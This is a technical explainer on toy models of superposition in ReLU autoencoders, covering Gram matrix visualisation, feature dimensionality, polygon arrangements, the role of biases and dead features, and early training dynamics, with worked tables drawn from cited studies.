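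A network's overlaps cannot all be negative once it has stored many features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a related result for arrangements whose overlaps all have the same magnitude. If there are more than m + 1 directions, all but at most one of them have a fairly balanced mix of positive and negative overlaps.

How the overlap is distributed within a row also matters. A total squared overlap of 1 might come from a single entry of −1, as in an antipodal pair, or from a hundred entries of magnitude 0.1. The single entry can disturb the output only when one particular other feature is active, whereas with the small entries any of a hundred features disturbs it slightly. A plot shows the first case as a few dark cells among large blank areas and the second as faint color throughout.

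### Reducing a row to a number

With hundreds of features, reading individual cells becomes impractical, so researchers calculate summaries from G. Elhage and colleagues used four.

The length of a feature's direction, ‖W_i‖, shows whether the network has stored the feature. The second summary measures how much the other features overlap with that direction:

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is zero if feature i has a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues say that when the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i can.

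Feature dimensionality combines the two:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

This time the sum includes feature i itself. Each feature in the pentagon has a squared length of 1, and its squared overlaps with the other four sum to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5. Its dimensionality is therefore 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, which is an equal share of two dimensions among five features. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Shi and colleagues show that dimensionality is identical to the "feature capacity" that Scherlis and co-authors used for their quadratic model.

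The fourth summary, m/‖W‖_F², is an average over the whole network. The denominator is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries of W. It equals the sum of the diagonal of G, which served earlier as a rough count of stored features, so the ratio is roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature.

All four can be calculated from G alone. The table compares the pentagon with two arrangements of two features in one dimension: the antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], and the blend, W = [0.71, 0.71], from which neither feature can be read.

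| Summary | From G | Pentagon | Antipodal pair | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | √G_ii | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Summed squared overlap | Σ_{j≠i} G_ij² / G_ii | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature dimensionality | G_ii² / Σ_j G_ij² | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dimensions per stored feature | m / Σ_i G_ii | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pair and the blend have the same feature dimensionality, because squaring the overlaps discards their signs. A dimensionality of 1/2 therefore does not show that a feature can be read back. The summed squared overlap is lower for the blend than for the pair. Only the lengths and signs in G distinguish them properly.

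The average has other weaknesses. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used its inverse, features per dimension, as a baseline for their own measure. They note that it requires knowing the true features and that it changes when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. Feature dimensionality doesn't change under such rescaling, so it can be well above zero in a network that has stored nothing yet, because all the weights are equally small. For this reason, it needs to be read alongside the lengths.

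The features' dimensionalities can add up to at most m. To see how close trained networks come to this limit, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsity between 0 and 0.99. The totals were close to m throughout, but fell slightly further below it when features were very sparse. They proved that if the total is exactly m, the features split into groups that occupy perpendicular parts of the hidden space, and each group forms a tight frame. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the three features of the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the other two each have 1/2, for a total of 3.

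A total dimensionality near m is clearly a product of training only in the wider networks. For random directions of equal length, the dimensionalities add up to roughly nm/(n + m − 1). With 1,024 features, that is already 15.8 in a network with 16 dimensions, but only about 342 in one with 512. A total of exactly m also does not imply recognizable shapes. Ivanov and colleagues note that being a tight frame identifies a shape uniquely only for simplices, such as the triangle and tetrahedron, in which d + 1 features share d dimensions. For other shapes, they need further information from G.

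### The fractions and the shapes behind them

Elhage and colleagues applied these summaries to their networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature leveled off first at 1 and then at 1/2, where the features form the antipodal pairs described earlier.

They then plotted the dimensionality of every individual feature. The points clustered along lines at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with another line at 0 for features that the network had not stored. Each fraction corresponds to a group of features arranged as a particular shape:

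| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality | Overlaps of one feature with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 (three times) |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 (twice) |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −0.33, −0.80 (twice) |

A square antiprism resembles a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. The overlaps given for it assume a height that makes the dimensionality exactly 3/8. Only the last two shapes have positive overlaps, because only they have more than two features per dimension. Above that ratio, some overlaps must be positive.

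There was no line at 1. When every feature is active on every input, the network can fill its 30 dimensions with arbitrary mixtures of all 400 features, because no mixture is better than another. The dimensionalities then average 30/400, or 0.075, even though the network uses one dimension for each mixture it stores.

The shapes recall the Thomson problem, which asks how to place a given number of like charges on a sphere so that their electrical energy is lowest. Several shapes in the table are solutions to it, including the square antiprism for eight charges. Elhage and colleagues derived the connection from the loss on inputs with one active feature. If the stored features all have length 1 and the same importance, and the biases are zero, this loss depends only on the interference term:

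Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(G_ij)² / 3

The features then act like points on a sphere that repel each other only when they are less than 90 degrees apart. By this formula, a triangle whose features are separated by 100, 100 and 160 degrees has no interference, and neither does an equilateral one. So the preference for the equilateral triangle has to come from inputs with two or more active features.

The formula gives 0.318 for the pentagon and 0.333 for dropping one of the five features and arranging the other four as a square. With these idealized lengths and zero biases, the pentagon is therefore only slightly better on inputs with one active feature.

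Elhage and colleagues also explain the regular shapes by what the network discards. Storing three features in two dimensions loses one direction in the space of inputs. With an equilateral triangle, the lost direction is (1, 1, 1), so adding the same amount to all three features leaves the hidden vector unchanged. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with colors. If red, green and blue form a triangle, dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same hidden vector. This is the best direction to lose when features are sparse, because inputs with all three active are rare.

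Some expected fractions were missing, such as 3/5 for five features sharing three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found points at 2/3 and 1/2 instead. The best arrangement of five charges on a sphere is a triangular bipyramid, two three-sided pyramids joined at their bases. It consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Features in the triangle have a dimensionality of 2/3 and those in the pair 1/2, and features in different parts do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suggest that training favors such divisions because they limit how many features can disturb an output at once. This might also explain why two- and three-dimensional shapes appear in a network with 30 dimensions.

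The shapes become distorted when features differ. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and obtained a regular pentagon. The other four features moved away from one feature when it was made more common, and closer to it when it was made rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network switched to a square and dropped it. In a plot of G, the dropped feature's row and column are blank, and the rest shows the square's pattern of 0s and −1s. Because these networks were hard to train, Elhage and colleagues fitted each one several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. A single run may look less regular.

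Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that in the quadratic model of Scherlis and co-authors, features tend to form one large overlapping group where the ReLU network forms small shapes. The fractions therefore depend on the loss and output function as well as the sparsity of the data.

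### Large networks without polygons

The polygons can also disappear when the same kind of network is large. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained ReLU autoencoders with up to 8,192 features, all equally important and equally likely to be active. They used separate matrices to compress and reconstruct the input, so they examined the product of the two, which plays the same role as G.

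In one example, with 512 features that were each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries were all about 1.29 and the biases were all about −0.18, both varying by only 0.01. The diagonal exceeds 1 to make up for the negative biases. The off-diagonal entries were much smaller, averaged roughly zero and looked like random noise. The matrix had no block structure, and no feature was paired with a particular other feature.

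To check whether a few large overlaps were hiding in the noise, Cowsik and colleagues calculated a ratio for each row:

Σ_{j≠i} |G_ij|³ / (Σ_{j≠i} G_ij²)^{3/2}

This equals 1 for an antipodal pair, about 0.61 for a pentagon, and 0.04 for 511 overlaps of equal size. Even the highest value in any row fell toward zero as the number of features grew, so no small group of overlaps dominated any output.

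This explains why individual entries stop mattering. When many small contributions add up, their total follows an approximately normal distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. The bias can cancel the mean. The loss then depends on three numbers: the common diagonal value, the common bias and the variance of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues proved that, with the diagonal scaled to 1, this variance is at least

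(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The second is the smallest possible average of the summed squared overlap per feature. For five features in two dimensions it is 1.5, as in the pentagon. Reaching the minimum requires a symmetric matrix with equal non-zero eigenvalues, which a network with tied weights can also produce. A tight frame can therefore be a set of small polygons or a single large group that includes every feature.

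To test the explanation, Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix by hand. They started with a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles, and selected m of its rows. Multiplying the selection by its transpose and dividing by m gives a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and the least possible interference. Plotted in color, it has a repeating pattern like a Persian rug. They then chose the best common diagonal value and bias. The loss closely matched that of trained networks, whose matrices look like noise. In networks of this size, a striking pattern in the off-diagonal entries can make almost no difference to performance.

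*Emergent phases of superposition* treats the two pictures as different regimes. Small shapes appear when there are few hidden dimensions and few active features, and the statistical picture applies when there are many of both. This fits the results of Cowsik and colleagues, whose networks with only 128 features had less uniform diagonals, especially when features were rare and the hidden layer was narrow. They suggest that interference varies more between outputs when the matrix is small.

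Even in large networks, the diagonal is uniform only above the critical width. Below that width, the diagonal has blank cells for the features the network has dropped, and these cells are the main information in the plot.

Among the features that remain, a brighter diagonal cell does not reliably indicate a more common feature. When Guo, Liu and Gore made some features more common than others, the common ones had slightly shorter directions, because their larger share of the hidden space left less interference to correct. Liu and colleagues, whose optimizer pulled lengths toward 1, instead found that common features were more likely to have directions longer than 1.

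## What do the biases add to the picture?

The Gram matrix G leaves out the bias, which shifts each output's weighted sum before the ReLU. If only one feature is active, an entry of 0.4 in G causes an error when the bias is zero and has no effect when the bias is −0.4 or lower. Two networks with the same G can therefore give different outputs.

The most exact results on this come from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied the limit of very sparse data, in which every input has exactly one active feature, whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The loss then has an explicit formula, which they used to find the lengths and biases at which the gradient is zero for several regular polygons in two hidden dimensions. The losses below follow their convention of summing the squared error over all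 outputs and averaging it over inputs.

### Features the network drops

A dropped feature's output is the same on every input, and the best constant output is the feature's average value. When exactly one of n features is active, this average is 1/(2n), or 0.083 for six features. If the bias is negative, the output is always zero, no matter how negative the bias is.

A feature that the model doesn't store has a blank row and column in G whether its bias is negative or equal to the feature's average value, so only the biases distinguish the two cases. For six features, five of them stored as a pentagon, Chen and colleagues give a loss of 0.0687 if the sixth bias is negative and 0.0618 if it equals the average.

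This use of the bias matters less as features become rarer. In the standard data, supplying the average removes 3p/4 of a dropped feature's error, which is 75% when the feature is always active, 7.5% at p = 0.1 and under 1% at p = 0.01. In the 10,000-feature networks of *Emergent phases of superposition*, where p was 0.005, it removes about 0.4%. The biases in those networks still formed two distinct groups, one for stored features and one for dropped ones, as the lengths did.

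A network without biases may learn a substitute for them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) examined a related network without biases. When features were common, the network seemed to represent half of them correctly and approximate the other half with a constant offset. It could produce this offset by giving the outputs for that second half small positive weights from every feature, so that the weighted sum varied little between inputs. A hand-built network with this design matched the losses of the trained ones.

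Stored features can have positive biases too, if many features are active at once. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis describe training networks with six on/off features and two hidden dimensions at a range of sparsity levels. At the lowest sparsity, 0.426, the lowest-loss solutions had only positive biases. A likely reason is that the feature vectors in a regular polygon add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries in each row of G add up to minus the squared length of a feature vector. When most features are on, the interference is therefore negative on average, and a positive bias offsets it.

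### Small positive overlaps

When data is sparse, stored features usually have negative biases. Elhage and colleagues explained that a slightly negative bias cuts off small positive interference, and that longer directions then compensate for what the bias subtracts from the signal. The values that Chen and colleagues calculated show the size of these effects. The first three columns of numbers below are theirs or follow directly from their lengths, and the other columns are calculated from those. The "leak" is what reaches the output of each neighboring feature, which should be zero.

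| Corners | Length | Bias | Diagonal of G | Neighbor's entry in G | Own output at value 1 | Leak at value 1 | Own output is zero below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 1.370 | 0.423 | 1.088 | 0.141 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 1.744 | 0.872 | 1.126 | 0.254 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 2.098 | 1.308 | 1.131 | 0.341 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.404 | 1.700 | 1.113 | 0.409 | 0.54 |

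In the pentagon, a feature active at 1 sends 1.370 to its own output, and the bias reduces this to 1.088. Each neighbor receives 0.423, which the bias reduces to 0.141. The other two outputs receive −1.108 and stay at zero. A pentagon with directions of length 1 and no biases has smaller overlaps in G, 0.309 instead of 0.423, but its leak to each neighbor is more than twice as large because no bias reduces it.

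The leak also disappears at lower values, because a feature in the pentagon leaks into its neighbors' outputs only when its value is above 0.67. Its own output is exact at a value of 0.76, too high for larger values and too low for smaller ones. A value of 0.5 gives an output of 0.40, and values below 0.21 give zero. In the octagon, the output is zero for all values below 0.54, which is more than half of the possible active values, even though every direction is long.

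To see how much the bias and the length each contribute, we can apply the formula from Chen and colleagues to five features in two dimensions and restrict what the network may adjust:

| Pentagon | Length | Bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, no bias | 1 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Best length, no bias | 0.916 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Length 1, best bias | 1 | −0.125 | 0.028 |
| Best length and bias | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.016 |

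Without biases, the best directions are shorter than 1, because shortening them reduces the leak. With biases, the best directions are longer than 1. Dropping one feature and storing the other four as a square costs at least 0.057, so the pentagon has a clear advantage only once the biases are included. (The idealized lengths and zero biases used earlier made the two look almost equal.)

A more negative bias reduces the leak into neighboring outputs but also weakens the active feature's own output. A bias of −0.309 with length 1 would remove the leak completely, but it would weaken the signal so much that the loss would rise to 0.076, higher than with no bias. At the best setting, about 72% of the remaining squared error is in the active feature's own output and 28% is in its neighbors' outputs.

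Longer directions also inflate the count of stored features when it is estimated by adding up the squared lengths. The sum is 6.8 for the best pentagon, which has five features, and 10.5 for the hexagon, which has six. The longer directions do not affect feature dimensionality.

Elhage and colleagues give the compensating length as ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i), but the result depends on the sign convention for the bias. Their definition of the model adds the bias, so b = −0.282 and the formula gives a length of 0.78, which is wrong because it is shorter than 1. Their section on phase changes subtracts the bias, so b = 0.282 and the formula gives 1.39. This is close to the pentagon's squared length of 1.370 but not to its length of 1.170.

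A more transparent rule, with the bias added, is to require the output to be exact at value 1:

‖W_i‖² = 1 − b_i

This gives squared lengths of 1.28 for the pentagon and 1.62 for the hexagon. The best values are slightly higher, at 1.37 and 1.74, because overshooting at the top of the range reduces the undershoot in the middle.

When features tend to occur together, a positive overlap can help, and the bias then has a different effect. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on data in which each feature indicated whether a particular word occurred in a passage of text. When "Christmas" was the only word present, its output was just 0.2. In 81% of the validation samples that contained the word, interference from the other words brought its output closer to 1. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false positive. The drawback was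 a weaker output when "Christmas" appeared in an unusual context.

### Features that are only on or off

Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and exactly one is on at a time. Place k feature directions at equal angles around a circle, with k at least 4. The network makes no errors if it meets two requirements:

1. The active feature's own output is 1, so ‖W‖² + b = 1.
2. Its neighbors' outputs are 0, so ‖W‖² cos(2π/k) + b ≤ 0.

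Features further around the circle have smaller dot products, so the second requirement covers them too. The shortest directions that meet both requirements have

‖W‖² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/k)) and b = 1 − ‖W‖²

| Features k | Squared length | Bias | Neighbor's entry in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.41 | −2.41 | 2.41 |
| 12 | 7.46 | −6.46 | 6.46 |
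| 100 | 506.8 | −505.8 | 505.8 |

Any number of features therefore fits in two dimensions without error. For k = 12, the biases cancel all the interference between neighboring features, even though their overlaps of 6.46 look severe in a plot of G. The scale of G is also partly arbitrary, because directions longer than the minimum still give zero loss as long as the bias is 1 − ‖W‖².

This depends on both assumptions about the data. With k features, a feature's output is zero whenever its value is below cos(2π/k), which is 0.87 for 12 features and 0.998 for 100, so a small reduction in the active value can make the output zero.

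The hexagon also fails if two features can be on together. If its corners are numbered in order, the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to the direction of feature 2, so turning on 1 and 3 gives the same hidden vector as turning on 2 alone. The network then outputs 1 for feature 2 and 0 for the two features that are on.

The hexagon in this table has length √2 and bias −1, and Neubauer and Assis identify it as the best solution for their sparsest data. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same hexagon has no leak, because a neighbor's output receives x − 1, which is never positive. But the active feature's output is 0 for values up to 0.5 and 2x − 1 above that. The loss is

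∫ x² dx (from 0 to 0.5) + ∫ (1 − x)² dx (from 0.5 to 1) = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The hexagon that Chen and colleagues calculated for such values has a loss of only 0.048. Even a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has a loss below 0.083. On the on/off data, however, their hexagon has a loss of 0.145, while the other hexagon has none. Two networks can therefore have the same shape and sparsity but need different lengths and biases because their active values are distributed differently.

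Neubauer and Assis noticed that their hexagon was missing from the earlier classification. They quote Zhongtian Chen's explanation that it lies on a boundary where the loss formula is not analytic (roughly, not smooth enough for the methods used). The difference in data also matters, because with evenly spread values, raising the biases slightly from −1 lowers the loss, so this hexagon is not a point where the gradient is zero.

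The autoencoder needs negative biases only because the standard loss counts errors in inactive outputs. In *alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein used a loss that counted only the error on one chosen active feature. One of their networks had 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. When only the chosen feature was active, its output was the largest for more than 50 of the 100 features. A commenter objected that ignoring inactive outputs makes the task unrealistically easy. The objection is sound for the standard autoencoder, which is meant to copy the zeros as well.

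### Dead features

If a bias is negative enough, the output stays at zero even when its own feature is active. Researchers call such a feature dead. Its direction can still have considerable length. When only one feature is active at a time, a dead feature i has no effect on any output if three conditions hold for every other feature j:

- G_ii + b_i ≤ 0, so feature i cannot turn on its own output.
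- G_ij + b_i ≤ 0, so no other feature can turn on output i.
- G_ij + b_j ≤ 0, so feature i cannot turn on any other output.

Within these limits, the direction of feature i can change without changing the loss. For example, take four features in two dimensions with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). Their Gram matrix is

```
 1.0   0.0  -1.5  -0.5
 0.0   1.0  -0.5  -1.5
-1.5  -0.5   2.5   1.5
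-0.5  -1.5   1.5   2.5
```

If the biases are 0, 0, −3 and −3, the last two features are dead. They have the brightest diagonal cells in the plot, but the network never outputs either of them. On inputs with one active feature, setting their directions to zero would not change the output. If we judged only by the length of each direction, we would count four stored features instead of two.

Chen and colleagues describe this kind of freedom in squares where two neighboring corners are dead. This leaves a quarter of the hidden plane unused, and the directions of dead features can lie anywhere in it, subject to limits on their length. If all four corners work normally, there is no such space. Their biases are zero, and any extra direction would have a positive dot product with at least one of the four corner directions, so a fifth feature's direction must have length zero.

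Because a pentagon's biases are negative, a dead sixth feature can have a small nonzero length without doing harm. It is harmless in any direction if its length is at most 0.282/1.170 = 0.241 and its bias is −0.282 or lower. Chen and colleagues state a looser limit, the square root of 0.282, or 0.531. A sixth feature of that length pointing straight at a corner would have a dot product of 0.62 with it and would leak 0.34 into that corner's output.

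Gradient descent has difficulty reviving a dead feature. When the input to a ReLU is negative, a slight change in the bias leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for that bias is zero. The bias then can't rise even to the feature's average value. Neubauer and Assis often found dead features in runs that started from random weights. Features that began with a short direction and a strongly negative bias generally stayed dead.

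The freedom is exact only when features are active one at a time. In the four-feature example, if feature 1 and the dead feature 3 are both active at 1, output 1 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and falls to zero, so feature 1 is lost. This happens occasionally with ordinary sparse data, so training can lower the loss somewhat by shortening or redirecting a dead feature's vector.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested whether a silent output means the feature is gone. Their autoencoders had 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and four hidden dimensions, with separate weights for compressing and reconstructing the input. Two features, A and B, had opposite directions. After normal training, they added a penalty on B's output and trained the network further with the compressing weights fixed.

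The detection score is the chance that an input containing B gives a higher B output than an input without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the penalty, the score was 0.505. Restoring only B's bias to its earlier value raised it to 0.815, averaged over 100 networks. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The feature was therefore still partly readable, although changing a bias only moves the cutoff and cannot fix cases where the network ranks inputs in the wrong order.

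The result depended on freezing the compressing weights. In a smaller set of networks where these could train at the same rate as the others, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Samanta and colleagues traced part of this to interference, because B's contribution weakened even when the loss included only the other 15 outputs. More flexible decoders could still detect some information about B, so neither a silent output nor a very short direction proves that a feature has been completely removed.

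## What changes in the weights and biases as training proceeds?

The plots so far show networks after training. To see how a network reaches its final arrangement, researchers save its weights and biases at intervals during training and plot each snapshot the same way.

### Recording a run

Saving W and b is enough, because G can be computed from W. With 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, each snapshot of W and b contains 12,400 numbers, compared with 160,400 for G and b.

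Recording snapshots at logarithmically spaced steps, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, usually works better than recording them at equal intervals, because early changes can be fast while later ones take thousands of steps. But the gaps become wide late in the run. If some features rearrange within 200 steps somewhere between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the snapshots on either side show the change but not whether it was sudden. The loss and the lengths of the feature directions take up little space, so it makes sense to record them much more often than the full matrices. Measuring the loss reliably also requires a large, fixed set of test inputs. With 20 features that are each active 1% of the time, 82% of inputs are all zeros, so the loss on a small random batch varies a lot by chance.

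All the frames of a run need the same color scale. For G, a range of −1.5 to 1.5 leaves room for trained diagonal entries above 1. Many plotting programs instead stretch the colors to fit each image, which can be misleading at the start of training. For example, if a network with five hidden dimensions starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, its diagonal entries average 0.0005 and its overlaps are typically about 0.0002. On the fixed scale, the first frame is correctly blank, because the network has not stored anything yet. With stretched colors, the same frame has a bright diagonal on a fainter, mottled background, so the network appears to have stored every feature with moderate interference. The effect grows with the number of hidden dimensions, m, because the diagonal entries of random weights are larger than the typical overlap by a factor of about √m.

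Sorting the features can also create apparent order. When features are equally important, a plot may group them by how they overlap at the end of the run. If every frame uses that final order, features that later form a pair or polygon are already grouped together in the first frame, where chance overlaps between them are easy to mistake for the start of that structure. Some of the resemblance might be real, since features that start roughly opposite could be more likely to end up as a pair. One check is to sort the early frame of a different seed in the same order and see whether it looks just as structured.

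Sorting each frame by its own overlaps is worse because it makes an untrained network appear to be full of nearly antipodal pairs. In five dimensions, the most negative cosine between one random direction and 19 others is typically about −0.77.

### The linear phase

If the starting weights are small enough, we can work out the first part of training by hand. The derivation below assumes plain gradient descent, and time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

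1. At first G is almost zero, so each output is close to its bias. The best constant output is the feature's average value, μ = p/2, and the bias approaches it at a rate of 2I_i. (If the biases start at zero, the ReLU initially blocks some inputs, but the others soon push the bias above the tiny interference.)

2. Once the bias is larger than any negative interference, the output is positive on every input. The ReLU then does nothing, and the network is linear.

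3. With the biases at their best values, and ignoring terms of fourth order in the weights, the loss is

   L ≈ Σ_i I_i v_i (1 − 2‖W_i‖²)

   where v_i is the variance of feature i, which is p/3 − p²/4 for the standard data. Overlaps appear only in the terms we ignored.

4. Gradient descent therefore lengthens each direction without turning it:

   dW_i/dt = 4 I_i v_i W_i, so ‖W_i(t)‖ = ‖W_i(0)‖ e^(4 I_i v_i t)

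Each feature's direction grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's importance times its variance. The biases settle much sooner. At p = 0.1, a bias approaches its feature's average about 16 times faster than the direction grows.

The growth slows as the squared length approaches 1. For a feature that does not overlap with any other, the full equation is

d‖W_i‖²/dt = 8 I_i v_i ‖W_i‖² (1 − ‖W_i‖²)

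This gives an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The table applies it to features with p = 0.1, a starting squared length of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01. The first feature has importance 1, and each later one is 0.7 times as important as the one before.

| Feature | Importance | Steps to reach squared length 0.5 | Squared length at step 3,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,700 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 5,300 | 0.06 |
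| 3 | 0.49 | 7,600 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 10,900 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 15,600 | 0.0009 |

All five directions start growing at once, but because the growth is exponential, the diagonal cells seem to brighten one after another. When the first is half bright, the second is barely visible. The times do not account for overlaps, so they are more useful as a guide to the order than as a forecast for a real run.

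More common features also appear earlier, as long as p is below 2/3, where the variance peaks. A feature that is active 10% of the time grows about nine times as fast as an equally important one that is active 1% of the time. *Emergent phases of superposition* reports a similar order, but it compares fully trained networks of different widths, so it does not show which features a single network learns first.

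### How well does other research support this?

Studies of linear autoencoders support the derivation most directly. Golikov and colleagues give the training equation for an autoencoder with tied weights and no ReLU, biases or importances. When the weights are small, this equation implies the same exponential growth. They also prove that when the hidden layer is much wider than the input, learning along each independent direction of variation in the data follows its own logistic curve, at a rate set by the variance in that direction. That limit has no bottleneck, so features do not compete for dimensions.

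Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien studied linear networks with separate compressing and reconstructing weights in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019). When the starting weights are vanishingly small, each component stays near zero until a time inversely proportional to its singular value (a measure of its strength in the data) and then appears suddenly. Smaller starting weights separate these times further. The same is true of the logistic equation above, because smaller starting weights delay every feature but do not change how long the visible part of its rise takes.

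Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, also provide evidence from non-linear networks, though with the non-linearity in the hidden layer rather than at the output. They trained a network with three hidden neurons on synthetic inputs of 1,000 numbers, and its error fell in steps. Between the steps, the error matched that of PCA with one, two and then three components. Whether the steps were visible depended on how much the components differed in strength. These networks cannot do better than PCA, but the toy autoencoder can because of the ReLU at its output, so the results do not show what happens after the linear phase. Refinetti and Goldt's versions with tied weights also failed to reach the PCA error, which the toy autoencoder does reach.

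*Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) covers autoencoders with both tied weights and a ReLU, but the ReLU is again in the hidden layer, which has very many neurons. Each principal direction of the data also follows its own S-shaped curve in this setting. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) shows that a two-layer ReLU classifier initially learns much like a linear model, under symmetry assumptions and when only the first layer is trained.

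None of these is the toy autoencoder. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026), a study of how ReLU networks learn linear functions, still describes the training dynamics of non-linear models as not well understood.

### When the approximation fails

The linear phase ends when negative interference can push an output below zero. A feature with value 1 and an overlap of −0.05 with another can cancel a bias of 0.05, which is the average value of a feature with p = 0.1. If the feature vectors point in random directions in five dimensions, their overlaps typically reach this size when their squared lengths are about 0.11. At p = 0.01, a squared length of about 0.011 is enough, so the ReLU starts to matter sooner when the data is sparser.

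Ordinary starting weights may already be past this point. Xavier initialization, a common default, gives each weight a variance of 2/(n + m). For n = 20 features and m = 5 hidden dimensions, the average squared length is then 0.4 and a typical overlap is about 0.18. At p = 0.1, the ReLU sets many outputs to zero from the first step, so the linear phase derived above does not occur.

The Adam optimizer, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This largely cancels the differences in growth rate between important and unimportant features, so their diagonal cells can brighten at more similar times. A plot of G during training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting weights and the optimizer.

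### Equally important features

When all features have the same importance and frequency, they also grow at the same rate, so while the weights are small, G is its starting pattern multiplied by a growing number. In plots of G, this pattern seems frozen if the color scale is reset for each frame, but gradually emerges from a blank plot if the scale is fixed.

If the data are dense enough for the network to stay linear, the weights obey dW/dt = 4vW(I − G), where I is the identity matrix. The m non-zero eigenvalues of G all rise to 1 along logistic curves, while its eigenvectors never change. The network therefore ends up storing m random mixtures of features, determined by its starting weights. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the diagonal entries of G average 0.25 and the overlaps are typically about 0.1 in size. Every row of the plot shows color, but this is not superposition, because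 the network cannot recover the separate features.

This calculation also shows that the linear phase cannot produce the stored and dropped groups of features found in the 10,000-feature networks of *Emergent phases of superposition*, because it lengthens all equally important features alike. The groups must form after the ReLU has started to affect the outputs.

### How overlaps and negative biases enter

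With unequal importances, a linear network eventually fills its five dimensions with the five most important features. The sixth may grow at first, while some dimensions are still unfilled, but then it shrinks. Its component v along the direction of stored feature j changes at a rate of 2v(I_6 − I_j). Because feature j is more important, I_6 − I_j is negative and v shrinks toward zero.

The ReLU can reverse this. Suppose the first five features have dimensions of their own and the sixth has a small component pointing opposite to the fifth. As in an antipodal pair, the fifth output is then wrong only when both features are active. For small p, the sixth direction now grows at a rate of about

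2(I_6 v − I_5 p²/3)

With the importances in the table and p = 0.1, this rate is 0.0088 per unit of time, whereas in the linear network the component would shrink at 0.0044. The same formula gives only 0.0037 for a component opposite the first feature, so the sixth feature's direction turns toward the opposite of the fifth's. On the plot, the diagonal cell for feature 6 and a negative cell linking it to feature 5 brighten together. This derivation applies only to the start of the process, but the change it describes leads toward the arrangement that trained networks reach, in which the less important features share dimensions first.

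Before the sixth output responds to its own feature, its bias rises to the feature's average value, 0.05. Once the output responds, a positive bias mainly causes errors on inputs where the feature is off, so the bias falls back toward zero. The early rise is easy to miss on a color scale wide enough for trained biases.

Negative biases come from positive overlaps. The general rule for a bias is

db_i/dt = 2 I_i × average of (x_i − x'_i), counting only inputs where output i is positive

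An input pushes feature i's bias down when the feature is off but other features leak into its output, and up when the feature is active but its output is too low. Suppose the sixth direction has a small component pointing the same way as the fifth. If the fifth bias stays at zero, this component shrinks, because the sixth feature causes an error in the fifth output almost every time it is active. If the bias can change, the leak pushes it below zero, which reduces the error caused by the overlap. Negative biases and positive overlaps can therefore develop together. As the biases fall, the directions lengthen, as in the trained pentagon.

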